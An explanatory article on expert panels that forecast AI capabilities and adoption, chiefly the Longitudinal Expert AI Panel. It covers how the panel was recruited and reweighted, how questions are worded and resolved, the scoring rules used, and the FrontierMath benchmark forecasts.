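# Expert forecasts of AI capabilities and adoption: what panels ask and what the spread of answers means

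## Who sits on expert panels and how they are asked

An expert panel is a fixed group of specialists whom researchers ask, once or repeatedly, for numerical forecasts. In 2025, researchers asked members of one such panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), what percentage of US ride-hailing trips, such as those booked through Uber or Lyft, self-driving cars would provide in 2030. The organizers put the figure for the last quarter of 2024 at 0.27%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert answered 20%. A quarter of the experts answered 10% or less, and another quarter answered 40% or more.

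The range from 10% to 40% covers the middle half of the experts' central guesses. It shows how much they disagreed, and doesn't mean the true figure will probably fall within it. How much we can learn from it about taxis depends on who the experts were, how they came to be on the panel and what the organizers asked them.

### Reading a panel's answer

Suppose that five people answer the taxi question and that each gives three numbers instead of one. The figures here are invented.

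| Forecaster | 25% chance the share is below | 50% chance the share is below | 75% chance the share is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| B | 6% | 10% | 15% |
| C | 15% | 20% | 26% |
| D | 12% | 40% | 60% |
| E | 50% | 70% | 85% |

Each row is a quantile forecast, which lists values and the probability the forecaster gives to the outcome falling below each one. Forecaster A thinks the share is equally likely to end up above or below 4% and has a 25% chance of exceeding 8%.

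The answers in the middle column, in order, are 4, 10, 20, 40 and 70. The median is the middle answer, 20. A percentile marks a position in this ordering, so the 25th percentile is a quarter of the way up, at 10, and the 75th is three quarters of the way up, at 40. The interquartile range runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile and holds the middle half of the answers, though only roughly with five people and more closely with several hundred. Researchers like the median because one extreme answer has little effect on it. If E had said 100 instead of 70, the median would still be 20, while the average would rise from 28.8 to 34.8.

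Reports on panels often refer to "the median expert", but this may not be a real person, because each column's median is calculated separately. In this small panel, the median of the first column is 12, which is D's answer, and the medians of the other two are 20 and 26, which are C's, so the "median expert" forecast is 12, 20, 26, which nobody on the panel gave.

The table also shows two kinds of spread. The interquartile range of the central answers, 10 to 40, measures disagreement between forecasters. The range from 12 to 26 reflects individual uncertainty, or how wide a typical forecaster's own range is. The two can be similar on real questions. For the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, Murphy and colleagues report an interquartile range of 9% to 30% for the experts' central answers and 9% to 28% for the median expert's own range. Neither range is a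 confidence interval for the outcome.

### Surveys before LEAP

Researchers have polled specialists about AI for well over a decade. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. About 170 of some 550 people replied. That response rate leaves room for nonresponse bias, in which the people who answer differ from those who don't in ways that affect the results. As a sign of this, Murphy and colleagues note that specialists in the theory of AI were both more likely to respond to the survey and more likely to worry about AI's effects.

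The best-known series of surveys began in 2016, when Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Further surveys followed in 2022 and 2023. The samples grew from 352 respondents to 2,778, making the last survey far larger than LEAP. However, answers in the series shifted with the wording of the questions, and the respondents, who know how the systems work, have no special knowledge of labor markets or taxi regulation. Follow-up studies matched some respondents to their 2016 answers, but most comparisons between years are between different groups of people, so a change in the median could mean that researchers changed their minds or that different researchers responded.

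The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, brought together 169 people. Some were domain experts and others were superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Participants debated long-term dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and the organizers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

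The Forecasting Research Institute also runs LEAP, which began in June 2025 and which it plans to run every month for at least three years. According to its *About FRI* page, the institute builds on the work of its chief scientist, the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Tetlock and his collaborators gave the name "superforecasters" to the most accurate 2% of entrants in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored.

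### How LEAP found its experts

Murphy and colleagues wanted the people a policymaker would be most likely to consult about AI, and they drew up lists for four communities. For computer science, they chose highly cited researchers from different age groups and people who had written top-rated papers at leading conferences. The economists were highly cited writers on AI and technology, members of a standing panel of American economists, and people who attend economics conferences on AI. The industry list included contributors to the most advanced models and employees of well-funded AI companies. The policy list consisted of research staff at institutions prominent in debates about AI. RAND, Brookings and Epoch AI are among the institutions with the most members on the panel.

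They also invited people from TIME magazine's lists of the most influential figures in AI, twelve of whom joined. Invitees could recommend colleagues, which added 172 invitations. A recommended colleague had to meet the criteria for one of the lists or have more than 1,000 academic citations (300 for students and postgraduate researchers).

| Community | People on the full list | Of these, completed a survey | Share | Panel members by current job |
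|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% | 76 |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% | 76 |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% | 68 |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% | 119 |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% | 339 |

The last column is larger than the second, presumably because it includes the recommended colleagues. It also sorts people by where they work now, so someone invited for their academic papers who has since moved to an AI company counts as industry. The 339 people each completed at least one of the first three surveys, and fewer answer in any given month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) report counts 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

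By most outward measures, the panelists are eminent. Of the 76 computer scientists, 41 are professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions, and 54 of the 68 economists are professors. Twenty of the 76 industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. But about 93% of the people on the lists never completed a survey, and the share who did was by far the lowest in industry, whose staff see unreleased systems before anyone else.

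Two other groups answer the same questions for comparison. The organizers invited 67 superforecasters through the company Good Judgment, and 60 took part. Most of the 1,400 members of the public came from the institute's earlier online studies, where they had stuck with demanding projects for several weeks.

### What reweighting can and cannot repair

Two gaps between the invited and the responding experts stand out. Of those invited, 14% had ties to Effective Altruism, a philosophical and social movement that tries to direct resources to where they will do the most good, and many of whose members work on catastrophic risks from AI. Among respondents the figure was 28%. Staff of the top AI labs, by which Murphy and colleagues mean the ten laboratories behind the twenty models with the most training computation, made up 18% of those invited and only 8% of those who answered. (The definition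 of a tie to Effective Altruism is deliberately broad. It covers anyone whose work focuses on AI safety and anyone whose employer has had funding from the movement. LEAP's own money came partly from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to it.)

To correct for this, the organizers used raking, a standard method in opinion polling. Every respondent starts with a weight of one. The analyst lowers the weight of respondents with Effective Altruist ties until their share matches their share of the invited group, then raises the weight of top-lab staff until their share matches, and then does the same for age, experience, gender, continent and education. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the earlier ones, so the analyst repeats the cycle until all the shares are close to their targets. LEAP's organizers also gave each of the four communities a quarter of the total weight.

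| Characteristic | Invited experts (target) | Respondents, unweighted | Respondents, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to Effective Altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Average years of experience | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Has a postgraduate degree | 75% | 77% | 79% |

The match is good but not perfect, because the share with postgraduate degrees moved slightly away from its target. The headline forecasts hardly changed, which is evidence against the suspicion that an excess of people from one movement produced LEAP's results. Respondents also resembled the invited experts in seniority, since 50% of them had more than ten years in their field, compared with 56% of invitees.

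Raking cannot supply the views of people who did not respond. It assumes that, among experts who are alike on the measured characteristics, those who answered think like those who did not. Suppose half the staff of the top labs expect self-driving cars to take 60% of trips in 2030 and half expect 20%, and only the second half find time for surveys. Raking would double the weight of the people who say 20%. The weighted sample would match the population more closely on the measured characteristics, but the estimate would get worse. The survey data could not reveal this error because they would contain no answers from the first half. The headline results barely moved under reweighting, but this does not rule out such a bias, since the test covers only the characteristics that the organizers measured.

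Weighting also makes the result less reliable. Eight percent of a panel this size is fewer than thirty people, and after weighting their answers make up about a sixth of the result, so a few people's unusual views affect it more than they would have without weighting.

The weighting target is also a choice. Raking weights the respondents to resemble the list of invited experts, 60% of whom live in North America. A list with more engineers from Shenzhen or more transport regulators, for example, would have been a different target, and Murphy and colleagues claim representativeness only for the list they drew up. Industry people made up 36% of those invited, and weighting them at 25% reflects a judgment that the four expert communities should count equally. For the public, the organizers matched age, income, party and similar traits to the US population, but this doesn't correct for the fact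 that most of these respondents don't mind long surveys.

### What the panelists do

Each wave, or round of the survey, contains five or six questions. The organizers tell experts to expect to spend 30 to 40 minutes. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes, the median member of the public 29 and the median superforecaster 90. These are probably underestimates, because the timer stops whenever someone leaves the page, even to look something up. For comparison, a typical Pew Research Center survey takes ten to fifteen minutes. An expert who completes all twelve waves in a year earns $2,000, or about $167 a wave. Superforecasters receive half that, and members of the public receive $8 a wave. Participants can also win prizes for accurate forecasts, under scoring rules that reward them for stating what they really believe.

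Panelists answer some questions with a probability, such as the chance that AI will help solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. For others they give quantile forecasts, usually the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and for a few they give a single number. With each question, they see the rules the organizers will use to decide the true answer (the resolution criteria) and, where one exists, the latest known value of the quantity (the baseline).

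In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he used this material. He is also a co-author of the LEAP paper, so he is not a typical panelist. On the taxi question, he first checked what counts as ride-hailing and whether the engineering standard for self-driving cars was likely to change before 2030. Next he asked whether the organizers had calculated the baseline the same way they would calculate the final answer. He then looked at growth rates, assumed roughly a doubling every year, and arrived at 17.3% for 2030. Before settling on that forecast, he imagined that it had turned out wrong and considered the most likely reasons. Permissive regulation and a sudden expansion by Tesla could make it too low, while an accident and a regulatory backlash could make it too high.

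Panelists also write down their reasons, and the organizers award prizes for the best. Over three waves this produced 1.7 million words, more than 600,000 of them from experts and superforecasters. The reasons can change how a reader interprets a number. One question in Wave 5 concerned ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems' forecasts with a set that superforecasters made in 2024. The median superforecaster expected AI to pass that mark by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or the median member of the public (2033). Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) highlights written answers in which many of these superforecasters argued that the test favors machines and that passing it would prove little, so their earlier date may not reflect enthusiasm about AI. One noted that with enough systems entering every two weeks, some system would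 eventually pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the matter, but the reasons it cites come from the institute's own report.

### What the waves have covered

| Wave | When panelists answered | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summer 2025 | AI progress in general, including self-driving taxis and a hard mathematics benchmark |
| 2 | August–September 2025 | AI in science and medicine |
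| 3 | Autumn 2025 | Adoption and social impact |
| 4 | November–December 2025 | AI research and development, company valuations, hiring, data centers |
| 5 to 7 | Early 2026 | Security and geopolitics, the economy, robotics |
| 8 | April–May 2026 | Timelines for highly capable AI |
| 9 | May–June 2026 | Major risks |
| 10 | June–July 2026 | Benefits for health, wealth and life satisfaction |

Some forecasts are much easier to check than others. In Wave 4, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts forecast the total power capacity of the world's largest data centers in 2030, which can be looked up afterward. Their median forecast was 92 gigawatts, compared with 36 gigawatts in 2024. In Wave 8, the organizers asked for the year in which most LEAP panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence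 exists, so the answer depends on the panel's own later opinion.

Wave 8 was the first in which the organizers repeated an old question, which let them compare the same people's answers over time. In Wave 1 the experts had placed AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies, on which level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity and level 9 a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because these were the same people, new arrivals cannot explain the rise. Among all participants, 15% went up by more than one level, 11% went down by more than one, and the rest stayed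 within a level of their earlier answer. Surveys of two separate groups would have shown the small net rise but not these individual changes in both directions. The first three waves had drawn 399 experts and superforecasters in all, however, and those still answering after nine months may not be typical of those who started.

The next two waves relied heavily on conditional questions, in which panelists forecast the same quantity twice, once supposing that AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and once supposing that it progresses rapidly. In Wave 9, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Wave 10 used the same kind of question to ask about benefits. According to the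 Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects Americans' life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress. Comparing the two forecasts shows how much a forecaster thinks AI matters, but only one of the suppositions can come true, so nobody can ever check the other forecast.

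Since September 2026, language models have also answered some of the risk questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which a group of leading models estimates the probability of catastrophic events. The institute can ask the models a question again whenever the news changes, while the human experts answer about once a month and seldom see the same question twice.

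## How a question about AI is made precise enough to score

A panel's organizers can score a forecast only if people who disagree about AI can agree afterward on the right answer. They couldn't score "Will AI use a lot of electricity?" because people differ on what counts as a lot. In Wave 2, LEAP's organizers instead asked what percentage of US electricity consumption would go to training and running AI systems in 2027, 2030 and 2040.

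### Building the question

A question about AI's electricity use has to specify what to count, because nobody meters AI separately from other computing and outsiders can rarely find out what a given server is doing. Murphy and colleagues explain that the organizers therefore counted all the electricity used by AI-specialized servers, whatever work those servers do. This leaves out AI that runs on ordinary servers, so a panelist who expects much of AI to move to them should give a number lower than their estimate of AI's total demand.

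The organizers then gave panelists a baseline for AI's share of US electricity use. No official figure existed, so they estimated 1.0% for 2024 and linked to their reasoning. They also listed outside projections, including one from the research group Epoch AI that the share could reach around 10% by 2030. The median expert forecast for 2030 was 7%. A shared baseline makes it less likely that panelists disagree about the future only because some of them are wrong about the present. It can also pull everyone toward the same figures, and because every panelist saw the same page, the answers can't show how strong that effect was.

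The organizers then fixed the years and chose the US Energy Information Administration's figures to settle the question, with the International Energy Agency and peer-reviewed papers as other acceptable sources. If no credible figure appears, the institute will consult at least three experts on AI's energy use. Other LEAP questions have the same parts.

| Subject | Quantity | Baseline shown | Source of the answer | Fallback |
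|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered ones | 0% | List of US drug approvals, company reports | At least five outside experts |
| Jobs | Change in the number of US jobs since January 2025, for three groups of occupations | Yearly growth of 1.61% (white-collar), 2.67% (blue-collar), 0.44% (service) | US Bureau of Labor Statistics | At least three experts on labor statistics |
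| Science | Share of papers in three fields whose abstracts contain AI keywords | 3% in physics, 2% in materials science, 3% in medicine (2022) | New edition of the study behind the baseline | The institute repeats the study or pays someone to do so |
| Companionship | Share of US adults who say they use AI for companionship every day | 6% (July 2025) | Nationally representative polls | The institute's own poll |

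Each row is a compromise between what people care about and what somebody measures. "White-collar jobs" stands for six occupations, including lawyers, architects and software developers. A drug counts as AI-discovered if its makers relied significantly on AI in work that probably would not have happened without post-2022 AI capabilities, a judgment that may need an expert vote. The poll behind the companionship baseline let respondents define companionship themselves. For the science question, the original study's list of AI keywords has not been published, so anyone else who repeats the study will have to rebuild the list and may count different papers.

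Baselines can also contain mistakes. On the jobs question, the organizers showed panelists a wrong total for blue-collar employment in 2024, 4.53 million instead of 4.18 million. The growth rate beside it, 2.67%, was correct, but the wrong total implied growth of about 11%. The researchers who supplied the baseline for work hours assisted by generative AI later revised it.

### When the deciding body has rules of its own

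Who decides the answer can matter more than anything else in the wording. Panelists gave the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The answer is "No" unless the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each solution, credibly reports that a solution was found by AI or by people who testify that AI helped them substantially. If it does, five mathematicians who specialize in the field vote on whether AI's contribution was original, important and probably beyond what people could have done without it.

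Dan Mayland, the superforecaster and LEAP co-author, told the Forecasting Research Institute that he had read Clay's rules. Clay recognizes a solution only after a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. A "Yes" for 2027 would therefore have needed a published solution by the end of 2025. Mayland put the chance at 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved by then, gave further reason for caution, since Clay took seven years after publication to announce that the solution met its conditions.

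Then, on November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), computer checks had certified the proof by the next day, but the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its president described the rules as dating from "a pre-AI era". In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 4, 2026), the institute treats the proof as an event of great historical importance. It also defends the principles behind the rules, which concern correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, and sees value in an unhurried assessment.

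If the two-year rule holds, the 2027 question will resolve "No", although AI helped to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. A forecaster applying that rule could be very optimistic about AI's mathematical ability and still give the 2027 question a probability near zero. The 2030 question remains open, because a paper that appears by the end of 2028 could still qualify. LEAP's criteria can also be read more loosely, because they require a credible report from Clay that someone has found a solution and don't mention an award. If Clay declared in 2027 that the problem was solved but withheld the prize, the organizers would have to decide whether that was enough.

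### Where the right answer comes from

LEAP can resolve a question in three ways. Murphy and colleagues prefer the one they call ground truth, which relies on figures from reputable sources or research that the institute commissions. All the questions above use this method.

Where such data are missing, the organizers plan to use dynamic resolution. On the resolution date, they will ask panelists to "nowcast" the quantity, or estimate its current value, and will treat the panel's estimate as the answer. They will use this method for the work-hours question if no suitable survey exists. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research in which similar combined expert estimates proved accurate. Estimating the present is surely easier than forecasting it five years ahead. But the nowcasters come from the same panel that made the forecasts. If its members tend to overestimate how much people use AI,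 the forecast and the "answer" will both be too high, and the scores will make the panel look more accurate than it is.

The remaining method, an intersubjective metric, compares a panelist's answer with other panelists' answers and needs no outside data. One candidate is reciprocal scoring, in which two groups answer the same question and each member tries to predict the other group's median. Since the other group is presumably weighing the same evidence, a panelist's best strategy is usually to work out what the evidence supports. But reciprocal scoring can't detect a mistake that everyone makes. The organizers used no intersubjective metric in the first three waves, and they were still running experiments to choose among several when they published their paper.

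They deliberately left a few questions unscored. They considered the question about AI's place on a ten-level scale of technologies too subjective to resolve, so in that wave they offered ten $200 prizes for thoughtful written reasons instead.

### Three forms of answer

Depending on the question, panelists give a probability, a quantile forecast or a single estimate. One set of single estimates began in Wave 1, when the organizers asked panelists an open question about the main cognitive limitations of AI systems. They grouped the replies into seven limitations, including hallucination, shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory. In Wave 2 they asked what percentage of the panel's experts would still call each one serious at the end of 2030. This turned a vague topic into numbers that a later survey can check, though a single estimate doesn't show how unsure the panelist was.

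Before analyzing the answers, the organizers correct or discard impossible ones. They lower any percentage above 100 to 100, and they discard a quantile forecast whose values are out of order, such as one with a 25th percentile higher than its 50th. These checks and a few similar ones affect less than 1% of forecasts.

### Scoring a probability

For probabilities LEAP uses the Brier score, a measure that dates from 1950. If *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

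Brier loss = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% loses 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

This rule makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster really believes that the probability is *b* but reports *p*. The expected loss is

*b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*² = (*p* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)

The last term does not depend on the forecaster's report. The term (*p* − *b*)² is zero when the report equals the belief and grows with exaggeration or hedging. Someone who believes 60% expects to lose 0.24 by saying 60% and 0.33 by saying 90%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters expect to lose least by reporting what they believe.

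The score for a single estimate is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome. Under this rule, forecasters expect to score best by reporting the average of the outcomes they consider possible, each weighted by its probability.

### Scoring a range

For quantile forecasts LEAP uses the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss. Let *q* be the forecast value, *y* the outcome and *τ* the probability attached to the value (0.25, 0.5 or 0.75). Then

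loss = *τ* × (*y* − *q*) if the outcome is at or above the forecast value

loss = (1 − *τ*) × (*q* − *y*) if the outcome is below it

At the 25% value, the penalty is 0.75 for being one point too high and 0.25 for being one point too low. At the 75% value these penalties are reversed, and at the median both are 0.5.

The table compares two invented forecasts for LEAP's question about the self-driving share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, assuming the outcome is 12%.

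| Quantile | Higher forecast | Loss | Lower forecast | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8 | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 4 | 0.25 × 8 = 2 |
| 50% | 20 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 8 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| 75% | 35 | 0.25 × 23 = 5.75 | 20 | 0.25 × 8 = 2 |
| Total | | 10.75 | | 6 |

In both forecasts the outcome lies between the 25% and 75% values, so a simple count of hits would rate them equally. The lower forecast scores better because its median is closer to the outcome and its range is narrower. More than half of the higher forecast's loss comes from its 75% value of 35. The outcome fell below 35, as the forecaster thought likely, but by a wide margin.

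Why shouldn't a forecaster shade these numbers to improve the score? Consider someone deciding whether to raise the 25% value by one point, and let *F* be the probability they privately give to the outcome falling below that value. Raising it costs 0.75 if the outcome is below and saves 0.25 if the outcome is above. The expected change in loss is

0.75 × *F* − 0.25 × (1 − *F*) = *F* − 0.25

Raising the value reduces the expected loss while *F* is under 0.25 and increases it once *F* is over 0.25. The expected loss is therefore lowest where *F* equals 0.25, which is the quantile the organizers asked for. For any other quantile *τ*, the expected loss changes at the rate *F* − *τ* as the value rises, so the best report is again the forecaster's true quantile.

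The loss on one question is in percentage points and on another in billions of dollars, so the organizers rescale scores before comparing panelists for prizes. They also designed the prizes so that answering an extra question can never reduce a panelist's chance of winning.

### How prizes can spoil a good rule

All of this assumes that forecasters want the lowest expected loss, but a prize can give them a different aim. Suppose 200 panelists answer a single yes-or-no question, all of them believe the probability is 60%, and only the best score wins a prize. If they all report 60%, they tie. If one of them reports 100% instead, that person wins outright if the event happens, which they think is 60% likely. Their expected Brier loss rises from 0.24 to 0.40, but a bad score leaves them no worse off than second place, since neither wins anything.

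Murphy and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that large prizes for top performers can encourage extreme forecasts. Paying each panelist in proportion to their accuracy would avoid this. Basing a prize on many questions also helps, because a panelist who gambles on extreme forecasts then has to be lucky repeatedly. The paper leaves the full details of how LEAP turns scores into prizes to later updates, so it is hard to tell how strong the incentive to gamble is. Most of what experts earn from LEAP is a fixed payment for taking part, which presumably weakens that incentive.

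### A question that panelists read in opposite ways

In Wave 3, the organizers asked what percentage of weekly instructional hours, on average, American schoolchildren would spend using AI-powered tutoring or teaching tools at the end of 2027 and of 2030. The question specified dates, a quantity and a fallback, but panelists interpreted it in opposing ways. The organizers discovered this after the answers came in and left the question out of their analysis.

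The background material may have contributed to the confusion. No figure existed for the quantity itself, so panelists saw figures for related ones. One report found that 75% of students worldwide had ever used AI, and a survey found that 49% of American students used ChatGPT for schoolwork at least once a week. Both are percentages of students, but the question was about a percentage of hours. The organizers also gave panelists their estimate that a school week has about 28 hours of instruction. A panelist who wrote "7" might have meant 7% of the week or seven hours, which is 25% of the week. The panelists' written reasons may help to spot such confusion, but nobody can reliably convert the answers afterward.

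LEAP lost one of 18 results by dropping the question. Because the confusion was visible, it was less harmful than a misreading that still produces plausible numbers.

### The dispute over the 23%

In Wave 1 the organizers described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. In the moderate one, it handles nearly all such jobs that take up to five days, and self-driving taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid one, AI competes with or surpasses the best human minds, does years of research in months or less, and can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Panelists forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match in December 2030. The average expert answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49%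 for moderate.

The institute's November 2025 announcement of the panel, *Introducing LEAP*, originally reported these figures as probabilities, giving the average expert's view as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In the comments, a reader objected that panelists had forecast a vote share, not a probability. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario and someone who is 99% sure of it would both answer 30%. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

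A panelist's forecast of the vote share for "rapid" can be far from their own probability of rapid progress. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it happens, they expect 90% of the panel to recognize it. If it doesn't, they expect 20% to choose "rapid" anyway, out of enthusiasm or because they read the scenario loosely. Their best single estimate of the vote share is then 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 20 = 27%, nearly three times their own probability. The forecast vote share can also be lower than the panelist's probability if they expect the panel to be slow to recognize rapid progress.

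The organizers defended the design by arguing that a panelist's private probability of "rapid progress" can never be scored, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Anyone can count votes, however. They also argued that a whole panel's judgment deserves more trust than one member's. Even an expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens can give a useful forecast of what colleagues will conclude. They added that their main findings rested on many other questions.

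The original reading is partly right. The expected vote share equals the probability that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid", so 23% is that probability if panelists answered with their expected share. But without further assumptions it isn't the probability that progress will be rapid, which is how the public is likely to read it. It is also unclear how many panelists answered the question as written. The three scenarios fill several pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted to giving their own probabilities instead. Correcting the report later can't establish what each person meant.

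The institute corrected *Introducing LEAP*, which now states that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. This wording matches the question.

Critics also complained that the slow scenario isn't slow. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and panelists who expected less progress had no lower option. The organizers replied that "best matching" covers worlds that fall short of the slow scenario or go beyond the rapid one, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow one. Such disagreement about what AI can already do affects the forecasts in ways the answers don't show. Because each scenario combines several abilities, voters must also weigh one against another. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis goes beyond what the slow scenario describes for research,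 but a voter in 2030 will have to decide how much that counts if robots still struggle with dishwashers.

In Wave 8, the organizers worded the question about artificial general intelligence to avoid the confusion between shares and probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that such a system exists. A majority either agrees or doesn't, so the answer is a true probability. Panelists then forecast the year of agreement, supposing that it happens. The median expert gave a probability of 80%, with 2050 as the middle year and 2039 and 2065 as the 25% and 75% values. The years are easy to misread because they assume that a majority will agree before 2100. Someone who held exactly those views would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40%, which is half of 80%, and would not reach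 50% until some time between 2050 and 2065.

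## Forecasts of benchmark scores and the ceilings of benchmarks

Questions about benchmarks should be easier to settle than questions about artificial general intelligence, because nobody has to vote on the answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Panels favor benchmarks because scores are public, new scores appear often enough to show a trend, and a question about next year's best score can be settled next year.

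LEAP's organizers opened the first wave by asking panelists to forecast the highest percentage that any AI model would achieve on FrontierMath by January 1 of 2026, 2028 and 2031. FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred original mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. A model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, however good the reasoning. The problems are designed so that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right.

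### What the organizers fixed in advance

Epoch AI sorts the problems by difficulty. Tier 1 is at the level of a strong undergraduate or a mathematics olympiad, Tier 2 needs serious graduate training, and Tier 3 needs a specialist. When the organizers wrote the question, Epoch AI was adding a Tier 4 of problems that could occupy an expert for weeks or months. Murphy and colleagues explain that the question covers only Tiers 1 to 3. Including the new problems could have lowered the scores without any change in AI.

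The baseline was 19%, which OpenAI's o4-mini had reached by April 16, 2025. This was the best result that Epoch AI itself had reported. Panelists also saw that a weaker model, o3-mini, had scored 15.6% on Tier 1, 6.8% on Tier 2 and 5.8% on Tier 3.

The question is about the best score so far, which can only go up and depends on the test conditions. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 scored 25% with its usual limit on output length and 29% with a limit ten times higher. Some of that gap may be luck, since scores vary from run to run, but luck can also raise the best score so far.

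The organizers also anticipated three ways in which the benchmark might stop giving a usable number:

| Event | What the organizers do |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI changes the problems, other than by adding Tier 4 | They pay Epoch AI or a contractor to test leading models on the problems as they stood in April 2025. If that is impossible, they decide with at least three outside experts |
| Nobody reports a score in the year before the date, for example because scores have passed 90% | They decide with at least three outside experts |
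| Models have trained on the problems, and this has substantially raised their scores | They may adjust or disqualify the score |

The last rule covers contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions. The risk is unusual for FrontierMath because an AI company paid for the test. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and has access to their statements and solutions except for a holdout set of about 50.

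If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions, they should do worse on the holdout set, whose solutions the company lacks. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 42% of the holdout set and 52% of the other problems, a difference that is not statistically significant. On Tier 4, it solved 55% of the holdout set and 25% of the other problems. These results are reassuring, but the holdout set for Tiers 1 to 3 has only 53 problems, so a test like this could reliably distinguish a true advantage from chance only if it were more than 20 points.

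### What the experts answered

Murphy and colleagues give these figures for the experts' central forecasts:

| Date | Median expert | Interquartile range | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% | 27.3% to 37.5% | 10.2 points |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 41.3% to 70% | 28.7 points |
| End of 2030 | 75% | 60% to 90% | 30 points |

The median member of the public expected 50% by the end of 2030, which was lower than the experts' forecast for 2027.

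Another survey helps explain forecasts like these. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter, about FrontierMath and four other benchmarks. Epoch AI analyzed the results and found that people who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 tended to give higher FrontierMath forecasts. But some people expect benchmark scores to rise sharply and still think such machines are decades away, because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters.

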